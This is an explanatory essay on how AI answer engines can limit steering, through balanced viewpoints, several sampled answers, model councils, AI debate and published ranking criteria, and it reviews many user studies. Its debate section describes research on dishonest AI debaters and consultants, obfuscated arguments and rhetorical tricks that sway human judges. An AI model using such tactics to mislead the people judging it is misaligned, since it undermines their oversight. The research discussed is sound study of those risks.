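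A direct test would be to randomly assign people one of two opposite questions, then give half of each group a narrow answer and half a broad one. If the two groups' beliefs were closer together after broad answers than after narrow ones, the broad design would have reduced the query's influence. Comparing people's beliefs with the evidence would then show whether the broad answers had left them better informed.

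### Equal space for unequal evidence

The most common objection to showing several viewpoints is that it creates false balance. If 19 of 20 good studies found that raw milk raises the risk of infection, an engine that gave each side 50 words would make the evidence look evenly split. Leung and Urminsky raise a related problem. Where misinformation about a topic is common, broader results dilute it for some people but introduce it to others.

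OpenAI responds to this problem by asking that views get attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. In a hundred-word answer, the dissenting study would get about five words, enough to mention it but not to explain it. That is probably right for the infection risk, but acceptance and evidence don't always match. If 40% of the public believed that raw milk cures allergies and almost no research supported it, the belief would get much more space under one standard than the other, and OpenAI does not specify which should prevail. Overton pluralism relies on a definition of a reasonable answer that has the same ambiguity. As Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote it, an answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", so a popular but false belief could qualify.

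A better reply splits the question, stating the infection risk plainly and then balancing the positions on whether shops should sell the milk anyway. This limits equal treatment to disagreements that evidence cannot settle. Splitting works less well for words that mix fact and judgment, such as "safe", because people can agree on the number of infections and disagree about whether it is acceptable. The engine can then give the number and explain what the disagreement is about. Google withholds AI answers where reliable consensus is lacking, which avoids false balance but leaves readers to sort out the positions themselves.

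### Who decides which positions count

An engine that lists the positions on a question also signals to readers which positions are respectable. A viewpoint missing from an answer that claims to be comprehensive may seem more eccentric than one missing from an ordinary article. An answer can also include every side and still be slanted, for example by representing one side by its most careful advocate and the other by its most extreme.

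Language models have limits on what they will advocate. *POW* (2025) probed 28 of them with the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire, to find the most extreme positions each would espouse, which mark the edges of that model's Overton window. If an engine prompts a model to list the reasonable views, it may get the ones inside that window rather than the ones the public holds. Having two systems argue opposite sides does not solve this, because someone still has to choose the sides.

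The best reply is to take the positions from people instead of from the company or its model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this by letting participants write the statements and vote on them. Their method reduces the company's discretion, but the result still depends on who takes part. With about 60 people per question, three participants who agree can be enough to create a position, while a view held by one person in a hundred will often be missing. All the participants were English speakers in the United States. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends making this dependence explicit by letting the set of positions vary with the group that supplied it.

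OpenAI has consulted the public more broadly, but about the model's behaviour rather than the positions on each question. It asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models respond on value-sensitive topics. OpenAI kept the final decision, changing the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements it found and setting others aside for practical reasons.

Defenders of the design can also point out that every answer selects positions, even an answer that presents only one. An explicit list at least lets critics check the selection, because a reader who knows the subject can notice that farm-only sales are missing. Readers new to the subject, who depend most on the list, cannot notice the omission.

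### Which side comes first

Even an answer that selects viewpoints fairly and gives each a fair share of space has to put one of them first. OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy begins with the benefits and introduces the drawbacks with "However". Someone who stops after the first paragraph reads only the case in favour, but the "However" may lead those who read on to give the drawbacks more weight. OpenAI's guidance on balance covers how much attention each viewpoint gets but not the order in which they appear.

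Anthropic's test does not control for order either. The company argues that almost every model would fail a test with too many requirements, and that models would rarely pass if words such as "although" had to appear in the same place in both responses, because wording varies naturally even between balanced answers. That is a fair defence, but a model could still score well while consistently putting one side's objections in the opening line and the other's at the end.

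In a short balanced answer, order probably matters less than omission, since most people who read a hundred words will reach both sides. The engine can reduce the first side's remaining advantage by opening with a description of the disagreement, such as "People disagree about raw milk sales mainly because they weigh infection risk and personal choice differently." A reader who stops there still learns that there are two sides. Bing's side-by-side layout avoids putting one side below the other on a wide screen, but one is still on the left, and the engine may have to stack them on a phone.

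## Showing several sampled answers

A reader who sees only one answer, even a balanced one, cannot tell which of its features would appear every time and which appeared by chance. If someone asks an engine the same question twice, the second answer may open with a different point. Some designs use this variation to limit steering. They draw several answers to the same question, which is called sampling, and let the reader compare them.

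### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The developer can set a temperature, T, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

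Here sᵢ is the score of token i. Suppose a model has written "Raw milk is" and only three words can come next.

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| popular | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| nutritious | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always writes "risky". Higher temperatures make the probabilities of the three words more equal, but "risky" remains the most likely at any temperature. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a token sampled early can shape the whole answer. An answer that begins with "nutritious" will probably go on to discuss vitamins, while one that begins with "risky" will probably go on to discuss bacteria.

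At a temperature of 1, someone who gets a single answer has a 10% chance of seeing the "nutritious" opening. Someone who gets five has a 41% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and with ten the chance is 65%. Several samples can show an emphasis that a single answer would probably lack. But if the model almost never makes a point, all ten answers will probably leave it out.

Retrieval limits the variety further. If an engine searches once and writes five answers from the same pages, all five lack whatever the search missed.

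### From Bard's drafts to model councils

An engine can show the reader several sampled answers, summarise where they agree, or ask several models the same question and mark where their answers differ.

When Google opened its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, to the public in 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback* said that users would often get "a few different drafts" and could pick the best starting point. One draft appeared as the main reply, and a "view other drafts" button revealed three responses to the same prompt. 9to5Google (2023) observed that the drafts often added little information, except mainly on recipes and similar topics. Digital Trends asked for good places to have lunch in St. Louis and got lists with a few restaurants swapped. Drafts on how to start playing a video game differed only in wording, but a request for a poem produced three different poems.

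Google changed the feature within weeks. Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (2023) quotes the company as promising that drafts would be "more distinct from each other" and would help users "expand [their] creative explorations". The feature was for people choosing a text to work with, and Google did not present it as a way to protect against slant.

More recent features compare models from different companies. Perplexity, an answer engine, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three models, and each answers the question independently. The choices at launch included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, according to LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026). Another system then compiles a table showing where the answers agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. Users can also open each full answer, according to Mint's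 *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use Model Council.

Researcher, a report-writing tool in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has a feature of the same name. The feature gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both reports in full and adds a summary of their agreements, differences and unique points. Only members of Microsoft's early-access programme can use it. Both councils are built for long research questions, so someone who types a quick question about raw milk into an ordinary search box will not see one.

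### How readers respond to several answers

The user studies of this design mostly measured trust, comprehension and reliance. None measured whether showing several answers reduces attitude shifts on contested questions.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a design much like Bard's drafts, but with ten answers on screen at once. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students at one university, each considered one of four questions. Two were factual (who invented the lightbulb, and whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why), one was a logic puzzle, and one asked for advice on work-life balance. In varying order, everyone saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The researchers set the temperature to 1 so that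 the answers would visibly differ. After each condition, participants filled in questionnaires about workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

The three conditions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With 19 people, and no more than five per question, the study could have detected only large effects.

The interviews were more informative. Participants compared the answers and used agreement as a sign of accuracy. Disagreement between answers to the logic puzzle made some of them doubt the model, but participants were more willing to accept disagreement on the advice question. One person who received the same main answer about Jupiter each time said, "I wouldn't even check Google."

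That confidence can be misplaced. The logic puzzle asks which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, since Keira is the oldest child in her family. Yet eight of the paper's ten printed answers name Keira in their first sentence, so a reader who followed the majority would be wrong. Current models should find the puzzle easy, but they can still repeat the same mistake across several answers to a harder question.

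Another participant trusted multiple answers more because they could "always find some information that I really approve of". On a contested question, this could defeat the purpose of the design, because someone who already likes raw milk can read five answers and remember the one that praises it.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment that came closer to measuring a change in belief. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an initial answer, read one, two or three passages adapted from ChatGPT's output, and then answered three comprehension questions. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers varied the number of correct passages and their order.

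In a statistical model that allowed for these differences, contradictions between passages lowered people's rating of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension scores by 0.13. Some participants said the conflict had made them stop and think. The comprehension benefit was clear for people who read two passages, but the effect was not significant for those who read three. Average comprehension scores were similar for consistent and contradictory passages, so the benefit depends on the statistical adjustments.

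The paper also reports how many people switched from their initial answer to the one most of their passages gave. The table combines its figures for people whose initial answer differed from that majority answer. The first row includes people who read only one passage.

| Passages | Switched to the correct answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
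| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A single dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but disagreement seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, which is a drawback for readers who start with a mistaken belief.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied contradictions within a single answer. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations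 did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This supports the idea that visible inconsistency makes readers more careful, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions were not randomly assigned, so something else about those three explanations may have made people rely on the answers less. The finding also may not apply to separate drafts, where readers have to compare texts to notice a conflict.

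### Five answers that count as little more than one

The main weakness of sampling is that it averages out random variation between a model's answers but not the error they share. Suppose the evidence supports a safety rating of 2 out of 10 for raw milk, but a model's answers imply ratings of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Their average is 6, and a hundred more samples would leave it close to 6.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers provide:

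effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal. If each answer has variance σ², the average of n equally correlated answers has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. Solving for m gives the effective number.

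For answers from one model, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models. Suppose models' average ratings of raw milk have a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated answers from the same model have a standard deviation of 1 point around that model's average. Then ρ = 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8. Five answers from one model count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent answers. Ten also count as about 1.2, and the effective number never exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25, however many answers the engine draws.

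Using different models helps if their errors are less alike. Five answers with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent answers. But the formula for this effective number assumes that the models' tilts scatter around a fair answer. If every company's model tilts the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar text, averaging their answers doesn't remove that tilt, even if the effective number is high.

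The formula is only a rough guide for an answer engine, since people do not average texts as they would ratings. But it shows why five matching drafts from one model should add little to a reader's confidence. If the model consistently understates the risk of infection, so will every draft, and the reader may take their agreement as confirmation.

### How alike the answers are

Studies of actual answers find a lot of repetition, although they measure the similarity of text or choices rather than ρ. Two answers can share most of their wording and still disagree about whether shops should sell raw milk.

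In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 100 prompts to one of three small open models and drew ten answers per prompt. Only 756 of the 1,000 answers were unique. Half of the prompts asked a short question about a story, which makes identical answers more likely. After the researchers removed duplicates, 89% of the possible pairs of answers remained for Mistral's model but only 52% for Google's Gemma.

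Longer answers rarely match word for word but can still have the same content. While preparing their experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to 20 questions. They got the second response in each pair by repeating the question, rewording it, or asking the model whether its first answer was correct. The most common difference was paraphrasing, where both responses gave the same answer and supporting details in different words. Comparing such drafts doesn't show a reader what the model has left out.

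Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes an informal tool that asks 12 models for their top three of something, such as castles in Ireland, and tells each to give an independent opinion. A model gets full credit for ranking an item in the same position as the consensus of the other eleven, and half credit for ranking it in a different position. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for DeepSeek. Because such questions have many possible answers, models choosing at random would score far lower. The five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a blogger's tool, and some agreement is reasonable if certain castles are better than others.

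Combining models does not guarantee a complete answer either. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test of viewpoint coverage, the best answers from all eight models together left out nearly a third of the positions, so a table comparing models' answers could omit some readers' views entirely.

### Drawing more varied samples

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more variety. In the earlier example, doubling it from 1 to 2 nearly doubled the chance of the "nutritious" opening. But a higher temperature also makes every other unlikely word more likely, including wrong numbers and words that make no sense, so much of the added variety may be errors.

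An engine can instead vary the request. It might ask "What should I know about raw milk?", "Why do people drink raw milk?" and "Why do health agencies warn against raw milk?", running a new search each time. The answers then draw on different pages as well as differing in wording, but whoever writes the variants decides which angles are covered.

In verbalized sampling, the engine asks the model once for several different answers and an estimated probability for each, rather than asking the same question several times. When asked for a single answer, a model tends to give the most typical one, partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people often prefer familiar text. Asking for a set calls for a wider range of answers, and the model can avoid repeating itself because it writes each answer with the previous ones in its context. The engine can then show the whole set or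 draw one answer from it.

Unusual answers may be the most valuable ones when a user asks for a poem, but they may be false when the question is about raw milk. An engine that asks its model only for answers with a probability below 10% could turn up a neglected point about farm inspections or a claim that raw milk cures allergies. Showing these answers side by side with the common ones produces false balance. The stated probabilities do not solve this problem, because they are the model's estimates of how likely it is to give each answer, not of how well the evidence supports it. A reader who sees "8%" beside a claim could easily take it as a measure of the evidence.

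All these methods sample answers independently or ask for a range of answers. None makes the answers respond to one another, as happens when systems are assigned to argue opposite sides. The methods use randomness to inform the reader, whereas quantilisation uses it to limit how hard a system pursues a goal.

### Order and summary again

An engine that has several answers must arrange them. Bard showed one draft and put the rest behind a button, so anyone who did not press it saw a single answer. Laying the drafts out in a row still puts one first. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the question about the main answer when the first passage was wrong, after adjusting for how many passages were correct. An engine could shuffle the drafts for each reader, but this has the same limits as shuffling search results.

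Reading several drafts also takes time. Swoopes and colleagues gave participants up to two minutes to read one answer and up to four minutes to read ten. Few people who want a quick fact will spend that long, so the commercial features add a summary.

Summarizing sampled answers requires deciding which ones agree. One answer might call raw milk "safe for most healthy adults" and another "dangerous for children". A system could list these as a disagreement about safety or as two compatible statements about different people, and each choice would give the reader a different impression.

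Automatic measures of agreement do not reliably match people's judgement. Wu and colleagues had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were and compared the ratings with four common measures of text similarity. The best measure had a correlation of 0.75 with the ratings overall. On prompts from real chatbot conversations, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the measure and the model that wrote the answers. The language models that now write summaries may judge agreement better than these older measures, but they also choose how the summaries are worded.

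Perplexity's Model Council does more than mark where its three models agree. According to CIOL, an Indian technology site, its synthesiser also resolves conflicts between their answers where it can and writes a single answer. On a factual question, this may remove an error that only one model made. On a question such as whether shops should sell raw milk, resolving a conflict means taking a position or writing a compromise that none of the models gave. The reader again gets one composed answer, now with the added authority of three models. LeBigData warns that when several models converge, the result can look more reliable than it is.

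A more cautious summary would describe each difference in the models' own words and avoid counting votes. Both councils keep the full answers, so a reader can check the summary against them. But two research reports take much longer to read than the paragraph comparing them, and few people even open the links under an ordinary answer.

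## Having two systems argue opposite sides

When drafts are written separately, the reader has to work out which facts conflict and which claims are weak. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and reply to each other, and a person decides which answer is right.

### How the debate game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

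"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge may favour Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveller's passport, which neither opening answer mentioned, won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Debate should counter steering by omission. An answer in favour of raw milk can leave out the risk of E. coli, but the opposing system is more likely to win if it mentions the risk. It can also challenge emphasis, for instance by pointing out that a heavily stressed benefit comes from one tiny study.

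The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting. But they prove that, under ideal conditions, a short debate can replace a very long check. For example, suppose one system gives the number of primes below a million and the number in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

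More generally, the first system wins a two-step debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

There is an argument on the question that the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. With more steps, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle much harder questions, up to the complexity class PSPACE.

Readers can rarely settle a question about food safety by checking a single step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related weakness of debate, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest system hides an error so well that its opponent can only guess where it is. Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might believe whatever fits their existing views.

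An answer engine that showed debates to its users would be changing the original idea considerably. In the original game, both systems choose their own answers and may agree, whereas most experiments assign one of them a false answer to defend. A strong debate also follows a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration, so the debate about Bali could end without mentioning its beaches. Debate was also meant as a training method, so a trained system could give its answer without users ever seeing a debate.

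### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. Researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. This makes the consultant an unreliable advocate, which is much easier to outperform than a careful, balanced answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, mostly from a university debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the correct one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, the kind of omission an opponent can expose.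 When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% with debate and 80% with consultancy).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. When language models judged, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debaters could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not tell.

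*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o played every adviser and had relevant sources to cite. In both debates and consultancies, the advisers argued for three rounds and the judge could ask questions. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which took about 11 minutes each on average.

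| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

The figures in the last column are gaps between the two formats, although the paper's summary presents them as improvements from debate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap is much larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate. Sceptical judges improved with either format, and 2.7 points of their 4.7-point gap were already there before any adviser had spoken. The paper's text describes this gap as non-significant, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The difference between the two belief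 groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13 in a model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person). The study is therefore good evidence that judges are more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but weak evidence that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

Debate's benefit came from helping mainstream judges keep correct answers. They abandoned a correct answer in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, and corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions with either format. This is better than what Lee and colleagues found with contradictory ChatGPT passages, which seemed to make people harder to persuade whether they were right or wrong.

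In the same data, when a lone consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the correct one, the judge gave it up in about half of 140 sessions.

A newer experiment found a similar pattern but much lower accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

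The two groups, however, started ten points apart and, judging by their percentages, had only 92 and 80 members. A final gap of about nine points between groups that small could easily be chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two answers. The two studies' results may differ partly because Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer, while Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such text.

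### When one side argues more persuasively

Each side in a debate can supply a fact the other leaves out, but how they argue may still sway a reader. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and could not invent any. They described the case, made their arguments and then gave rebuttals, with six speeches in total.

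The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story. They then made altered versions by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways and leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. This made 68 debates in total, and 369 people judged one each. Each judge earned a bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

| Change to one side | What it involved | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
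|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Using information introduced early to influence later judgments | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal language that adds no substance | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | A longer case with one more supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
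| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single change had a statistically significant effect, but the combined effect was significant (p = 0.002). The researchers altered the argument accusing the culprit as often as the one accusing the innocent suspect, so the shift measures the effect of the rewriting rather than of which side was right.

People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker's case was altered, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's was. The shift of 8.6 points is half that difference. Switching which side uses the more persuasive style can therefore change the verdict of about 17 people in a hundred.

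Liu and colleagues chose debates that were likely to produce an effect. They showed each altered version to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The result shows that such rhetoric can sway people in a debate, but not how often it would in unselected debates. The longer cases also contained an extra reason, so the changes were not purely stylistic.

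The design also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not point out a newly added fallacy. Exposing such flaws is the main purpose of debate, so an opponent that had read the altered argument might have reduced the effect.

When the researchers asked about bias afterwards, 88 participants recognised the altered side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others (p = 0.014). Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less easily swayed by it, but people may also be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

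### Better than one advocate, but still open to influence

These findings are compatible because Rahman and colleagues compared a debate with a single adviser, while Liu and colleagues compared ordinary debates with altered ones. A debate can leave people better informed than a single adviser would and still give an advantage to the side that argues at greater length.

Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the style effect debate removes, because nobody in it read an altered argument on its own. If such an argument would shift verdicts by 20 points without an opponent, then the 8.6-point shift in a debate means that debate removed 57% of the effect, but if it would shift them by only 8.6 points, debate removed none. Researchers could find out by showing the altered argument alone to some people and with a reply from an informed opponent to others.

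For now, the evidence that debate counters omission is stronger than the evidence that it counters emphasis. Michael and colleagues traced about half of the consultancy errors to evidence that the judge never saw, which an opponent can supply in one sentence. An opponent has more trouble undoing the impression that a longer or more technical case is better.

### Debate against a balanced answer

An answer engine can also write one answer that covers both sides, instead of using a debate or a lone advocate. None of the experiments described so far compared human judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after a balanced answer.

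The closest comparison comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people checked factual claims with different kinds of help. Some saw a ChatGPT explanation that took one side, some saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, and some saw only retrieved passages. People who saw both sides were significantly more accurate than those who saw the one-sided explanation when that explanation was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages.

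The paired arguments did not respond to each other, so this was not a full debate, and the models were much weaker than current ones. But the result suggests that much of debate's advantage over a lone advocate may come from removing the advocate. The most common basis for people's decisions, at 41.8%, was which side's argument seemed more convincing, and length and jargon can affect that impression. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A reader who can open the sources may also have the same information.

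Debate has two further disadvantages compared with a balanced answer. It normally gives both sides the same number of words, which can create false balance. The better-supported side can point out that it has more evidence, but the two sides may still look evenly matched to the reader. A debate is also unlikely to raise a third position, such as allowing raw milk to be sold only on farms, because neither side gains by mentioning it.

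The main assumption also applies poorly to questions of value, where two sides can disagree without either telling a lie that the other could refute. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. All the human accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers.

### Who speaks first

A debate, like a list of search results, has to put one side first. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The researchers describe this as a substantial order effect, but they ran each story in only one order. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to solve. Researchers would have to run every story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

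Carro and colleagues cite evidence that judges may favour the second speaker in a debate if that speaker has already seen the first one's argument. They avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time, and they produced every debate in both orders.

### Whether people would read a debate

Debates are long compared with the answers people get now. Carro and colleagues' debates were at most 600 words, Khan and colleagues' were at most 900, and Michael and colleagues' averaged about 1,000. At 250 words a minute, debates of these lengths take about two and a half to four minutes to read, while a hundred-word summary takes less than half a minute.

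The participants also had reasons to keep reading that ordinary users lack. Researchers paid them, and Liu and colleagues' software made them open the speeches in order, wait a minimum time and mark each one as read before giving a verdict. Someone looking up raw milk on a phone may stop after the first speech and see only one side. Even Michael and colleagues' judges, who competed for accuracy on a leaderboard, sometimes stopped too soon. They had decided after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

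Shortening the debate may remove its benefit, since Carro and colleagues report that short debates did not improve accuracy in the first experiments. Engines could still spare readers from having to ask questions, since Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or just read a finished transcript.

People may also dislike being contradicted. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants found a chatbot that opposed their view less trustworthy and worse at communicating than the other chatbots, but they changed their opinions more after talking to it. A company that judged the feature by user ratings might drop it even if it worked. But a larger change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement, because an opposing chatbot can be wrong.

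An engine could avoid these problems by having another model judge the debate and showing users only the verdict. The result would then depend on the judging model, and Carro and colleagues found that debate does not reliably improve models' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

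*Beyond Detection* (2025) describes ED2D, a system that the public can use through a website. Several models retrieve evidence and debate whether a claim is misinformation, and the system produces a text meant to correct the reader's beliefs. These texts were about as persuasive as those of human experts when ED2D judged the claim correctly, but when it was wrong, they could strengthen a reader's misconception even if an accurate explanation by a human appeared beside them.

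## Publishing the criteria that order answers

A company can also publish its ordering criteria, the factors and weights its system uses to decide what to show and in what order. Unlike the designs so far, this leaves the answers themselves unchanged. American regulators tried this approach with airline booking systems more than forty years ago.

### Flight screens in 1984

In the early 1980s, most U.S. travel agents booked flights on computer systems owned by airlines, chiefly American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. An agent typed a route and a time, and the system listed the flights. American's research found that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and one on the first screen 92% of the time. When New York Air began competing with American between New York and Detroit in 1981, its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's list. Its bookings dried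 up and it abandoned the route. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted display rules in 1984. An airline that owned a reservation system had to offer a main display that did not order flights by airline, and apply the same criteria to every airline and route. It also had to tell anyone who asked what the criteria were and how much weight each had.

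The weights matter as much as the factors. Suppose a system scores each flight by adding its travel time in minutes to w times the number of minutes between its departure and the requested time, then lists the lowest score first. The system owner's flight takes 180 minutes and leaves 20 minutes from the requested time, while a rival's takes 190 minutes and leaves 5 minutes from it. The owner's flight is listed first if w is below 2/3, and the rival's is listed first if w is above that.

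owner's total = 180 + 20w
rival's total = 190 + 5w

The owner's flight comes first if the weight w is below 2/3, and the rival's comes first if w is above 2/3. Travellers care about both factors, so a list of the factors without the weight would look neutral even if the owner had picked w to favour its own timetable. A rival that knows w can recalculate the ranking and object.

Airlines also learned to exploit the criteria. Displays usually ranked a connection on one airline above a connection between two airlines, so large airlines put their own codes on small partners' flights. They gave some journeys with a change of plane a single flight number, which made them look like direct flights. The government let the last of the rules lapse in 2004, after the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

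The 1984 rules had some advantages that would be hard to reproduce for an answer engine. The criteria were few and numerical, and rival airlines had the money and motive to check them. The rules also combined disclosure with a ban on favoring particular airlines. With disclosure alone, Sabre could have kept listing American's flights first as long as it said so.

### What an answer engine could publish

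For a question about raw milk, an engine could disclose how much extra weight it gives health agencies on medical topics. It could also disclose whether it has a financial agreement with a dairy or a newspaper, and whether it used the reader's location or earlier conversations. It could also publish its instructions to the model that writes the answer, since an instruction to "put health risks first" can affect the reader more than any ranking factor and would not appear in a description of the ranking.

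Readers, publishers and auditors need different information about the criteria. A reader mostly wants to know about the answer on the screen, while a publisher wants to know why its pages stopped appearing. An auditor needs far more detail than either, and data to test it against, but can receive both in confidence. A company's fear of revealing its weights to competitors is therefore a better reason to withhold them from the public than from an auditor.

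### Which legal duties reach a chatbot

European law already requires several kinds of ranking disclosure, but legislators wrote most of the rules with lists in mind. Whether these rules cover a chatbot often depends on whether it counts as a search engine.

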